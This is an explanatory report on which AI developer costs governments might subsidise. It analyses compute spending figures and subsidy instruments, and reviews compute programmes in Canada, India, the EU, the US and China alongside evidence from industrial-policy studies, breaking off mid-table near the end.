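# Public subsidies for AI developers' compute and capital: choosing what to subsidise

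## What can a government subsidise, and what do AI developers spend money on?

A subsidy is money, credit or equipment that a government provides on better terms than the market offers. Governments have long subsidised farming, housing and scientific research, and more recently they have begun to subsidise AI developers, meaning the companies, universities and other organisations that build AI models. Most of this support has so far gone towards computing power, and developers have asked for cheaper capital too. But developers also spend money on salaries, marketing and electricity, so a government that wants to help them has to decide which costs to subsidise.

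Computing power, or compute, is AI developers' largest expense. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) uses the word for the services, hardware and infrastructure that carry out computational operations. In AI it mostly means accelerators, chips built for parallel arithmetic, of which the graphics processing unit (GPU) is the best known. Developers use them for training and inference. In training, the chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference is running the finished model whenever someone puts a question to it. More compute has tended to give better results in both. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, reports that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. The paper also explains that policymakers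 find compute convenient to hand out because chips are physical objects, which a government can count, give to one project and withhold from another. This is much harder to do with data or algorithms.

### Owning chips and renting them

A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to estimates in *The finances of AI* by the research institute Epoch AI. Few developers can pay that much up front, so most rent their compute. For example, cloud partners own virtually all the compute used by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

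A developer that rents its computing capacity can still carry much of the risk of owning it, because some rental contracts are hard to leave. Anthropic can leave its contract with SpaceXAI, for Nvidia chips, on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. But it owes Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end that contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach. These terms come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which covers the registration document (the S-1) that Anthropic filed in 2026 before offering its shares to the public. By November, the company's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s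 Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

### How the spending divides

Private developers publish little about their costs. In February 2026, Epoch AI compiled spending figures for three of them, using press reports for Anthropic and, for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the documents they had to release when they listed their shares that January. All three spent more on compute than on salaries, marketing and everything else combined.

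Anthropic's own filing now gives firmer numbers. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* reports operating expenses of $17.5 billion on revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. According to Observer, compute and infrastructure cost 58% of revenue, or a little under $10 billion. Personnel cost $1.711 billion, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. The shares below are calculated from these figures.

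| Developer and period | Total expenses | Compute | Staff | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (Epoch AI, from press reports) | $9.7bn | 70% | 30%, staff and other together | – |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $314m | 57% | 15% | 27% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $312m | 62% | 23% | 15% |
| Anthropic, July–September 2026 (company filing) | $17.5bn | about 56% | about 10% | about 34% |

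Two oddities in the last row need a word. The "other" share looks large partly because the quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' and others' donations or similar gifts, which

The total includes a charge for what Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* describes as a donation-matching programme. Without that charge, compute would make up about 64% of the total. The staff share is too low because Anthropic had not yet begun to charge a large block of employee share awards to its accounts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that $23.7 billion of expense from those awards is still to come, over an average of about two years. Spread evenly, that is close to $3 billion a quarter, well above the present personnel bill. Even with that expense included, compute would cost more than twice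 as much as staff.

Most of this compute does not serve customers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Of that, $2.38 billion went on running Claude for paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went on training, research and internal use. Z.ai spent an even smaller share on inference, $9 million of its $192 million compute bill.

Spending on compute has grown very fast. Anthropic spent $433 million on it in 2023, by Epoch AI's count, and $7.3 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal figure quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It spent about $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and at the third quarter's pace it would spend close to $40 billion a year. OpenAI probably spends more. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the previous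 year's amount, as Epoch AI reports.

### Why a rental bill can be an investment

A company that buys a chip records it as an asset and spreads the cost over the chip's useful life. If it rents the chip instead, it records the rent as an operating expense, like salaries and advertising, in the period when the capacity becomes available. Anthropic recognises the cost of its cloud contracts this way, "as compute becomes available to us", according to the filing quoted by Tom's Hardware.

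Economists define investment differently, as spending that brings a benefit later, whoever owns the equipment. A developer might rent a thousand chips for a year, train a model on them for six months and then use them to answer customers' questions for the other six. The rent is an operating expense all year, but only the first six months' rent is investment in the economists' sense, because it pays for a model that the developer can go on selling, whereas customers use up the answers as they receive them. Researchers' salaries are also investment when their work improves the next model.

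The developer mostly acquires knowledge this way. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only a tenth of it went into the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. That knowledge can lose its value quickly. For example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

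If a government offers a tax credit for "capital investment" and uses the accounting definition, a developer that rents its chips gets nothing directly, no matter how much of its work is research. The credit goes to the cloud company that owns the chips, and that company may or may not charge its customers less.

### The instruments

| Instrument | What the government provides | Cost it lowers for the developer | What the government gets back |
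|---|---|---|---|
| Compute voucher | A sum that the developer can spend only on computing capacity | Compute | Nothing |
| Grant | Cash for an agreed purpose | Wages, compute or other running costs, depending on the terms | Nothing |
| Tax credit | A lower tax bill in return for a certain kind of spending | Capital, if the credit rewards buying equipment; wages, if it rewards employing researchers | Nothing |
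| Loan | Money at a lower rate, or for a longer term, than private lenders offer | Capital | Repayment with interest, unless the developer defaults |
| Loan guarantee | A promise to repay the lender, in whole or in part, if the developer defaults | Capital, through a lower interest rate | A fee, if it charges one |
| Equity stake | Cash in exchange for shares | Capital | A share of any profit or loss |
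| Publicly owned machines | Computing time, free or below the market price | Compute | The machines, for as long as they remain useful |

These categories overlap in practice. A grant for compute works much like a voucher, and a cheap loan can pay for salaries. Tax credits can be less useful to young companies, because a developer with no taxable profit gains nothing from a credit that year unless the government pays it out in cash.

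### The reasons for paying

The oldest argument for public support of research is that knowledge spreads beyond those who produce it. Nagar and Eaves describe such research as a public good, meaning that nobody can keep others from using it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A university that publishes a discovery earns little from the companies and laboratories that build on it, so without outside support it will do less research than society would want, and more and more of that research needs compute. Their case concerns universities, non-profits and some socially minded start-ups. It fits commercial developers less well, because they keep their models to themselves and charge for access. Some of their knowledge still reaches competitors, however, and Epoch AI points out that if most research spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer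 can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. In theory, this should lead the first developer to spend too little on research, but there is little sign of that in spending on compute, which has been growing fourfold every year.

Another argument for subsidies is that a research project may be worth more than it costs and still fail to attract a loan, because the bank cannot judge its prospects and the developer has little to pledge as security. Economists call this a credit constraint. The evidence that leading developers face one is weak. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as its test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held more cash than all but two non-bank companies, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly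 strong*. thezvi puts the interest rate on its junior debt at around 8.5%, but a high rate may be a fair price for risk, and Anthropic's commitments are nearly seven times its cash. The argument is more plausible for small developers, which lack Anthropic's revenue and investors, though a lender who turns one of them down may also have judged the project correctly.

The remaining argument concerns harm to people other than the developer and its customers. A developer has commercial reasons to avoid some failures, because customers will leave a product that costs them money. It has much less reason to consider losses to third parties, such as the victim of a cyberattack that someone else carried out with its model. Economists would usually recommend taxing the harm or imposing legal liability for it. Heim and colleagues observe that some harms from AI could be too large for anyone to compensate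 afterwards, and conclude that preventive measures are appropriate in such cases. They list research into defences against the misuse of AI among the uses of compute that governments might subsidise. This argument supports subsidising safety work, but not compute for every purpose. If more capable models bring more risk to third parties, it counts against a general subsidy.

### Measuring the response

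Whatever its reason for offering a subsidy, a government needs to know how much the subsidy will change the recipient's behaviour. Elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by one percent. If the price of an hour on a chip falls by 10% and a developer rents 5% more hours, its demand has an elasticity of −0.5 and its total bill falls by 5.5%. If it rents 20% more hours instead, the elasticity is −2 and the bill rises by 8%.

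A developer's response to a subsidy also depends on how long it has to adjust. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a subsidy that began tomorrow could do little to change how much capacity arrives under those contracts this year. It might affect additional purchases, like the $5 billion of short-term capacity the company bought at a considerably higher price when demand exceeded supply in the third quarter.

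Additionality is the spending or activity that happens only because of the subsidy. Suppose a start-up plans to spend $10 million on compute in a year and receives a $2 million voucher. If it spends $12 million, the whole voucher was additional. If it spends $10.5 million, only $500,000 was additional, and the other $1.5 million replaced the start-up's own money, which it can now spend on salaries or marketing, or keep. This freedom to redirect money is called fungibility, and the largest developers have the most of it. A $100 million voucher would cover less than one day of Anthropic's compute at its late-2026 rate of spending, and the company would almost certainly have bought that compute anyway.

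## What do existing public programmes pay for?

Most existing programmes are meant for much smaller recipients than Anthropic. They support start-ups, universities and public bodies, for which a compute bill of a few hundred thousand dollars is a serious expense. Nearly all the programmes pay for compute but not salaries. Some governments pay part of the recipient's bill from a private cloud company, while others own supercomputers and give out time on them.

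| Programme | Who can apply | What the recipient gets | Price or rate | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada: AI Compute Access Fund | Companies with fewer than 500 employees | A refund on cloud bills of C$100,000 to C$5m | Up to 80% back from Canadian-owned providers, up to 50% from others | C$1bn, of which C$118m committed |
| India: IndiaAI compute | Start-ups, small firms, researchers, public bodies | Time on private companies' GPUs | About ₹65 per GPU-hour after the subsidy | ₹4,563 crore (about $530m) |
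| EU: EuroHPC | Researchers, public bodies, companies | Time on public supercomputers | Free, but companies must publish their results | About €7bn, 2021–2027 |
| US: NAIRR pilot | Researchers, teachers, students, non-profits, some small firms | Time on government machines and donated cloud credits | Set by allocation | About 5,000 top-end GPUs in 2025 |
| US: Genesis Mission | Research projects that the Department of Energy selects | Support for science that uses AI | Varies by project | Over $5bn in federal commitments |

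The last column lists money for some programmes and machines for others because governments publish different information, so it is a poor guide to which programme is the most generous.

### Canada's refunds

Canada launched the AI Compute Access Fund in March 2025 with C$300 million. To qualify, a company must have revenue or have raised a Series A round, usually its first large round of venture capital. The federal industry department's *Program Guide* (ISED, 2025) for the first round of applications lists training, inference and the fine-tuning of existing models as eligible uses. The fund therefore covers running costs at the same rate as investment.

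In November 2026 the government added C$700 million to the fund and changed the rates, according to *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (Stan, 2026). In the first round, a company could claim two-thirds of its costs if the machines were in Canada, even if a multinational owned them, and half if they were abroad. The rate now depends on who owns the provider, with a maximum of 80% for a Canadian-owned provider and 50% for others (BetaKit, *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*). A start-up that rents from an American company's data centre in Montreal could claim two-thirds of its costs in the first round but can now claim at most half.

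Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, defends the higher rate as a way to create demand for Canadian-owned infrastructure, but it could be expensive. A company that buys C$1 million of compute from a foreign-owned provider pays C$500,000 after the refund. It would pay the same on a C$2.5 million bill from a Canadian-owned provider. The Canadian-owned provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much for the same computing time before its customer had a financial reason to leave, and the government would pay C$2 million instead of C$500,000.

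Canadian-owned capacity may also be hard to find. The government's strategy document, quoted by The Logic, said small and medium-sized firms had "no affordable domestic option". In a Government of Canada (2026) announcement, the chief executive of the telecoms company TELUS said its first AI data centre had "completely sold out".

The refunds are one part of a larger plan. Canada has also set aside up to C$700 million to help build private data centres, according to ISED's *AI Compute Challenge*, and up to C$200 million to expand existing public machines, according to a Government of Canada (2025) announcement. Mondaq's *Canada Launches Artificial Intelligence Sovereign Compute Infrastructure Program* (2026) reports that a new public supercomputer could receive up to C$890 million over seven years. The November top-up has made the refunds the largest of the four.

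### One application from start to finish

Suppose a company in Toronto with 40 employees builds software that reads medical scans. It expects a cloud bill of C$1 million next year, before tax. Of this, C$950,000 is for computing and storage, and C$50,000 is for data transfer and a support plan, which the fund excludes. The refund depends on the provider:

| Provider | Refund in the first round | Refund in the new round |
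|---|---|---|
| Canadian-owned, machines in Canada | C$633,000 | C$760,000 |
| Foreign-owned, machines in Canada | C$633,000 | C$475,000 |
| Machines abroad | C$475,000 | C$475,000 at most |

The last cell is uncertain. Under the 2025 guide, refunds for machines abroad end in April 2027, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* that the new 50% rate applies only to providers based in Canada.

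The company chooses a Canadian-owned provider. If the steps in the 2025 guide still apply, it first sends the department a short statement of interest and should get an answer within five business days. It then submits a full application with a budget, a plan for selling the product, a strategy for protecting its intellectual property and proof that it has a compute contract or is arranging one. The current round is open until 4 January 2027 and accepts only health and life sciences projects. The department aims to decide within 60 to 90 business days of the closing date.

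If the company succeeds, it has 30 business days to accept the offer and cannot renegotiate it. When a project does not show strong benefits to Canada, the department can offer a repayable contribution, which is a loan, instead of a grant.

The company must pay its cloud bills before it can claim anything, and the department normally counts only costs incurred after both sides have signed. At C$250,000 a quarter, the company would get C$190,000 back from its first claim. The department tries to review claims within 30 business days, or about six weeks, and by then the company would have paid roughly C$375,000 in cloud bills. Over the year, the government would pay C$760,000 and the company C$240,000.

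These rules suit companies that already have the money. A company that cannot cover four or five months of cloud bills gets little help, however good its project is. Requiring a compute contract also favours applicants that were going to buy compute anyway. If the Toronto company had already planned to spend the full C$1 million, none of the refund would pay for extra compute. The whole refund would do so only if the company had planned to spend C$240,000 or less.

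Other Canadian governments can add their own support until public money covers all the eligible costs. A company in that position would have no financial reason to use less compute, at least until it reached the limit in its agreement.

### India's subsidised hours

India also relies on private cloud companies, but it first makes them compete on the hourly price at which they will supply GPUs. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for time through a government portal. The government normally pays 40% of the price and users pay the rest. Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates* gives the average price as ₹115.85 an hour, which comes to about ₹70 after the subsidy. That is close to the ₹65 Singh reports in *India's AI compute race*.

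Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister responsible, compared the Indian average of ₹115.85 an hour with a world price of about ₹259. On those figures, the bidding saved users about ₹143 an hour and the subsidy only ₹46. But the comparison overstates the saving from bidding, because the Indian average includes cheaper chips. For high-end computing, the minister put the price at about ₹150, or ₹90 after the subsidy.

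The programme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of ₹10,372 crore (₹103.72 billion, or about $1.2 billion at early-2025 exchange rates). Compute gets 44% of the budget and the mission's datasets platform about 2%, according to figures in Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. In *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that India should put data first because competition between large companies makes compute cheaper every year without India's help, and because India's real advantage is its many languages.

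He is right that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen, but chip rents can still rise when demand exceeds supply, as Anthropic found in the third quarter of 2026. In October, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian developers were struggling to obtain chips, memory and power. The argument for spending more on data holds even if chip prices do not fall. Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that even 50,000 advanced GPUs would not make up for a shortage of text in Indian languages.

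Developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, get different terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the government pays for all their compute. But in the best-documented case, the start-up Sarvam received ₹98.68 crore towards a bill of ₹246.71 crore, or 40%, according to the website veda.ng, which cites Indian press reports. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the state covered the other 60% in some other way. The government can also convert the money into shares, so it was not a plain grant. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* puts the government's likely stake at 1–2%.

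### Publicly owned machines

The European Union shares publicly funded supercomputers through EuroHPC. Nagar and Eaves report that researchers can apply for free time on them, and that companies can too if they commit to publishing the results. In 2024 the EU added AI factories, centres that combine supercomputers with support for start-ups and industry. It planned to have 15 of these centres by 2026 and to buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI.

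The publication rule fits the public-goods argument for subsidies well, because others can use what the company learns. By contrast, applicants to Canada's refund scheme have to show how they will protect their intellectual property, and the government claims no share of it. Canada may still gain jobs and tax revenue, but competitors and universities will learn less from the work.

The UK's AI Research Resource likewise gives researchers time on machines built for AI. For *Computing Commons*, Davies and Vipra (2025) interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and found that most public compute programmes mainly serve researchers. They also noted that large public machines can be difficult to specify and coordinate, while vouchers for commercial clouds may simply subsidise the companies that already dominate the market.

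In the United States, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot combines government supercomputers with cloud credits and other resources donated by companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that the pilot offered as much computing power as about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they considered too little for the country's researchers. By comparison, Sarvam alone received 4,096 H100s for six months.

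The Genesis Mission is much larger, but its purpose is to apply AI, supercomputers and quantum computers to scientific problems such as chronic disease and weapons design. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, reports more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a first group of 278 projects. Not all of this money pays for compute, and much of the work uses AI as a tool for other sciences. Microsoft is adding $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years, which researchers can spend on Azure, its cloud service.

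China has gone furthest towards treating compute as a public utility. Since 2021 the central government has been linking data centres and supercomputers into a national network, which researchers pay to use. Many of the data centres are in western provinces, where clean energy is cheaper. Cities have opened more than 30 AI computing centres, and some cities also give local companies compute vouchers. Chinese policy documents include both companies and universities among the intended users, and Huawei trained some of its Pangu models on a state laboratory's machines. American export controls limit how many advanced chips the network can contain, however much China spends.

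### Tax relief for data centres

Governments also subsidise compute through tax breaks that few people would call AI programmes. Many US states, for example, exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. In a state with a 6% sales tax, the exemption would save a company $600 million on $10 billion of servers, several times what Canada's fund has committed so far.

A developer that rents its servers may see none of the saving, as with a tax credit for capital investment. An exemption without a cap also becomes more expensive as construction grows and owners replace old chips, without anyone approving a larger budget. And it may do little to increase total compute. A data centre can serve customers in other states, so the exemption may mostly affect where a company builds. If neighbouring states offer the same terms, each may lose revenue while attracting little construction that would not have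 happened there anyway.

Canada has a different tax subsidy for capital. Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026) describes a new deduction that lets companies write off a wider range of equipment immediately. Suppose a cloud company buys C$1 million of chips and pays tax at 25%. If it deducts the cost over five years, it saves C$50,000 in tax each year. With the new deduction, it saves the same C$250,000 in total but gets it all in the first year. A developer that rents its chips gains nothing directly, because it can normally already deduct the rent in the year it uses them.

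### Who has received the help

Solomon told BetaKit that officials had expected a couple of hundred requests for Canada's refunds and received 1,500. So far, 89 companies have won support, with an average award of about C$1.3 million. They include a surveillance company, a virtual healthcare platform and a company that makes AI for regulatory work. ISED judged applications on technical feasibility, commercial potential, risk and benefits to Canada, according to its *Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI* (2026). The published criteria do not mention the safety of the applicant's models.

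Applications closed on 31 July 2025, and the government announced the first 44 awards on 12 May 2026, more than nine months later. It announced another 45 from the same round in November. A start-up that needed compute in 2025 had to pay for it alone or go without. When the government announced the C$700 million top-up, it had committed only 39% of the original C$300 million, so a shortage of money cannot explain the delay.

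In India, public bodies have been the largest group of users. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 were government projects, 46 came from start-ups and small firms, and 27 came from researchers or academia, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). By August the total had risen to 237, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

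India's programme has unused GPUs even though its developers complain of a shortage. In October 2026 an official acknowledged that too few people were using the programme's GPUs, and Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that suppliers might sell GPU time abroad. Singh's interviews suggest why GPUs go unused despite the demand. Leases are limited to seven days, which makes it risky to start a longer job. Many of the GPUs are better suited to inference than to training large models, and a state-run supercomputer has had outages. Founders told one consultant that they wanted predictable access more than a lower price.

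The programme's use is hard to judge from official totals. By June 2026, companies had signed up more than 45,000 GPUs, but these may not all have been installed. Suppliers had six months to install the first group, and Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* reported just over 17,000 in place in mid-2025. The government also reports approving 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 projects. That figure probably leaves out the foundation-model developers, because Sarvam's chips alone would supply about 18 million GPU-hours if they ran continuously for six months.

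### What has the money achieved?

Governments have mostly published inputs, such as money committed, chips installed and hours approved. India also reports some outputs, including 62 prototypes and 20 AI systems in use by public bodies. Two Indian start-ups also released three foundation models in November 2026. The largest, EKA-1, has 26 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and supports more than 100 human and programming languages. The figures do not show how many of these products would exist without the subsidy. The developer of the two smaller models trained them on Google's chips in Google's cloud, and could presumably have rented the same chips at the market price.

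To measure the effect, a government would need to compare recipients with similar applicants that it turned down. Canada is well placed to do this because it assessed applications competitively and interest far exceeded the number of awards. If it scored the applications, it could compare companies that narrowly won support with those that narrowly missed it. The two groups should be alike in most respects, so a later difference in their compute use, products or survival would be reasonable evidence of the refund's effect. The annual reports that the fund already requires cover only the winners, so they can show that a company spent the money properly but not what it would have done without the refund.

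### Many small awards or a few large ones

In its early years, the Indian programme mainly supported one company, Sarvam. Sarvam accounted for 88% of the ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies that the government had paid out by about September 2025. It also had 4,096 of the 4,423 GPUs allocated by then, according to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a news report reposted on an online forum.

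Hari Balaji, a consultant at EY India, thinks the government should concentrate its GPUs in this way because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in advanced models. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working on the same job, which many small awards cannot provide. But concentrating GPUs leaves far fewer for everyone else. The average Indian project has approval for about 39,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 64 GPUs for less than four weeks. Sarvam's six-month allocation could have supplied roughly 450 such projects.

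Concentrating the money on fewer developers would also not bring India level with the leading ones. India's entire five-year compute budget would cover about five days of Anthropic's compute at the late-2026 rate. A good model for Indian languages is a more realistic aim, and a large award to one or two developers might achieve it if the government chooses the right ones. PIB, the Indian government's press office, reports that 12 winners were selected from more than 500 proposals in the first two phases.

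Most start-ups want something smaller. Abhijeet Kate, a cloud consultant, told Singh that more than 60% of those requesting access wanted GPUs for inference, and another quarter of demand was for fine-tuning. Wide access suits these users, but Subbarao warns that a first-come, first-served system favours institutions that are already good at writing proposals. He would give researchers in fields such as language technology and safety a basic allocation with little paperwork, and give start-ups a first allocation that could grow if they produced results.

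Canada spreads its refunds across dozens of companies, but it has also agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion in a single developer, Cohere, which is more than the whole refund budget. Solomon discussed that investment in BetaKit's *Q&A* and argued that small companies struggle to find compute because large ones buy it all. Subbarao's approach lets a government start with small awards and learn which recipients use them well before it commits a large sum. The government would have to judge recipients by what they produce, because a developer can use up its GPU-hours without making anything worthwhile.

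## Should a subsidy pay for new investment or for running costs?

The case for a subsidy depends on what the recipient would have done without it, and the line between investment and running costs is only a rough guide to that. Economists usually advise governments to subsidise new projects and let firms meet their own running costs. A firm that can pay its engineers and its electricity bill will keep paying them without help, so subsidising those costs mostly makes its owners richer. If the firm cannot pay them, the subsidy may keep a business running that uses its staff and equipment badly. But a subsidy for a new project changes just as little if the firm would have gone ahead anyway.

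### The price of an extra dollar of compute

Suppose a developer would buy $80 million of compute next year without help. The government offers to pay half the bill, and the developer buys $100 million instead. Each pays $50 million, which is $30 million less than the developer had planned to spend. Only $20 million of the compute is additional, so each additional dollar of compute costs the government $2.50. Canada's refunds work this way, covering a share of the whole eligible bill.

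A cheaper design is a credit that applies only to spending above a base. If the government sets the base at $80 million and pays half of everything above it, the next dollar of compute still costs the developer 50 cents, so the developer has the same reason to expand to $100 million. The government pays only $10 million, but the developer has to find $90 million instead of $50 million, and one that can raise no more than $80 million cannot expand at all. This design therefore suits developers that have money and does little for those that cannot raise enough.

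| Scheme | Compute bought | Government pays | Developer pays | Public cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $80m | – | $80m | – |
| Half of all spending | $100m | $50m | $50m | $2.50 |
| Half of spending above $80m | $100m | $10m | $90m | $0.50 |
| Half of spending above $20m | $100m | $40m | $60m | $2.00 |

Setting the base is the hard part, because the government cannot observe what a developer would have bought unaided, and the developer gains by understating it. Past spending is easier to check, but a developer that knows this year's spending will become the base can postpone purchases. If it moves a $10 million order from December to January, the base falls to $70 million and next year's spending rises to $110 million. Its credit doubles from $10 million to $20 million, though it has bought no extra compute. It could also place its orders through a new subsidiary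 with no spending history, unless the rules treat related companies as one.

A base that moves with spending weakens the incentive even for an honest developer. Suppose the base is the developer's average spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar this year earns a credit of 50 cents, but it also raises the base by 33 cents in each of the next three years. If the developer is still spending above the base, it loses about 17 cents of credit each time. After four years these losses have cancelled the credit, and the developer has gained only the temporary use of the money.

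A government could avoid both problems by fixing the base at what each developer spent before developers knew about the credit. That might work for years in a slow-growing industry. But the leading AI developers' spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so a developer that plans to buy $80 million of compute may have bought only $20 million the year before. In that case, as the last row of the table shows, the government pays $40 million for the same $20 million of extra compute, which is hardly better than having no base.

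### Evidence from other industries

Britain's Regional Selective Assistance programme long gave grants to firms, mostly manufacturers, that invested in poor areas. The grants covered up to 35% of a project's cost. In 2000 the European Union changed the rules that decided which areas qualified, so some areas gained or lost eligibility for reasons unconnected with their own economies. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, used this change to separate the effect of the grants from the economic decline that had made areas eligible. They found that a rise of ten percentage points in the maximum subsidy rate increased manufacturing employment by 10%. The whole effect came from small firms, while large firms took the grants without increasing their activity.

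*The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the study, gives firms with under 50 workers as an example of small firms and suggests why size mattered. A large firm runs many projects at once, so officials cannot easily tell which it would have dropped without a grant. It can also add jobs at a subsidised plant and cut them at another. The programme's formal criteria excluded projects that would have gone ahead anyway, but officials had no good way to check. A large AI developer would be at least as hard to check, since it can move work between data centres more easily than a manufacturer can move a production line.

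A much bigger Italian programme of investment subsidies supported 77,000 projects between 1996 and 2007, at a cost of almost €26 billion. The government scored the applications and funded them in order of score until the money ran out. In *Making Subsidies Work*, Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2025) compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it. The winners invested 43% more during the three years of the subsidy, and after six years they employed 17% more people. Extending the comparison to other recipients, the researchers estimated that each euro of subsidy produced nearly three euros of investment in the north of Italy but only one in the south, although the rules about what firms could buy were the same.

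The Italian results look more favourable to large firms than the British ones do. In an earlier version of their paper, Cingano, Palomba and colleagues (2023) found that the subsidy raised employment by 22% at small firms near the cutoff and by 8% at large ones. The large firms started with more workers, so they added about five jobs each, compared with 0.7 at small firms, and each new job at a large firm cost the government less. But these figures imply that the average "large" firm had only about 60 workers. The British and Italian findings may therefore conflict less than they seem to, and neither gives much reason to expect that a subsidy would change the plans of a company with thousands of employees.

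The length of an evaluation also matters. Cingano and colleagues cite Bronzini and de Blasio's 2006 study of the same Italian programme, which concluded that firms had mostly brought forward investments they already planned. An AI developer could easily do the same with a compute subsidy that lasted only a year. Anyone who measured only that year's spending would count the purchases as additional and miss the fall in spending the year after.

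### Early grants and later ones

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms in two phases. In 2013, Phase 1 paid up to $150,000 for about nine months of work to show that an idea could succeed. Winners could then apply for Phase 2, which paid up to $1 million over two years. In *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, Howell (2019) studied more than 4,500 firms that applied to two of the department's offices between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would win, so she could compare firms that narrowly won with similar firms that narrowly lost.

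The small early grant (Phase 1) raised a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250%, its employment by about 19% and its revenue by about 15%. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), Howell found that it also roughly doubled a firm's chance of raising venture capital afterwards. Her 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, gives the change as a rise from 10% to 19%. The later grant (Phase 2) doubled a firm's citation-weighted patents but had no statistically significant effect on its employment or revenue. Phase 1 produced about 20 citation-weighted patents per $100,000 and Phase 2 about two, based on the averages in the 2019 report and assuming maximum awards.

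The true gap may be wider. Too few firms entered each Phase 2 competition to allow the same method, so Howell compared winners with losers without accounting for their ranks. If the winners were better firms to begin with, this comparison made the Phase 2 grant look more effective than it was.

These results do not show that investment is a better use of public money than running costs, because Howell could not observe how firms spent their grants. A start-up that is testing an idea probably spends much of its money on salaries, which are usually recorded as operating expenses. She found larger effects for young firms and for those with less access to finance, and each previous award a firm had won reduced the effect on its patents by about 20%.

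In AI, the nearest equivalent to Phase 1 might be a grant to test a new training method on a small model. A grant for the full-size training run after investors had seen the test results would be closer to Phase 2. The comparison is loose, since AI experiments can cost far more than $150,000 and patents capture little of what AI developers learn. But it suggests that public money will achieve more before a developer has something to show investors than after.

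Even when a subsidy produces additional research, that research has to be worth its cost. In *Frequently Asked Questions About US Government Funding for R&D*, Clancy estimates that an extra dollar of government research funding brings $2 to $5 in economic benefits. His estimate draws partly on comparisons, like Howell's, between narrow winners and narrow losers, and it counts large benefits to firms other than the recipient. A subsidy that mostly replaced a developer's own spending would bring a much lower return.

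### Keeping weak firms alive

Studies of applicants cannot easily show whether subsidies protect weak firms at the expense of better ones, because the better ones may never have applied. *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2018) instead uses a model of the whole economy, fitted to US data on innovative firms from 1987 to 1997. Firms in the model need skilled workers both to do research and to manage the products they already sell. Some firms are better at innovating than others, and a good innovator can become a poor one. When a firm drops a product that is no longer profitable, it frees skilled workers whom other firms can hire for research.

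The researchers then tested three subsidies, each costing 1% of GDP, and looked for the best tax or subsidy on operations. They measured welfare by the change in consumption that would make households equally well off.

| Policy | Annual growth | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26% | – |
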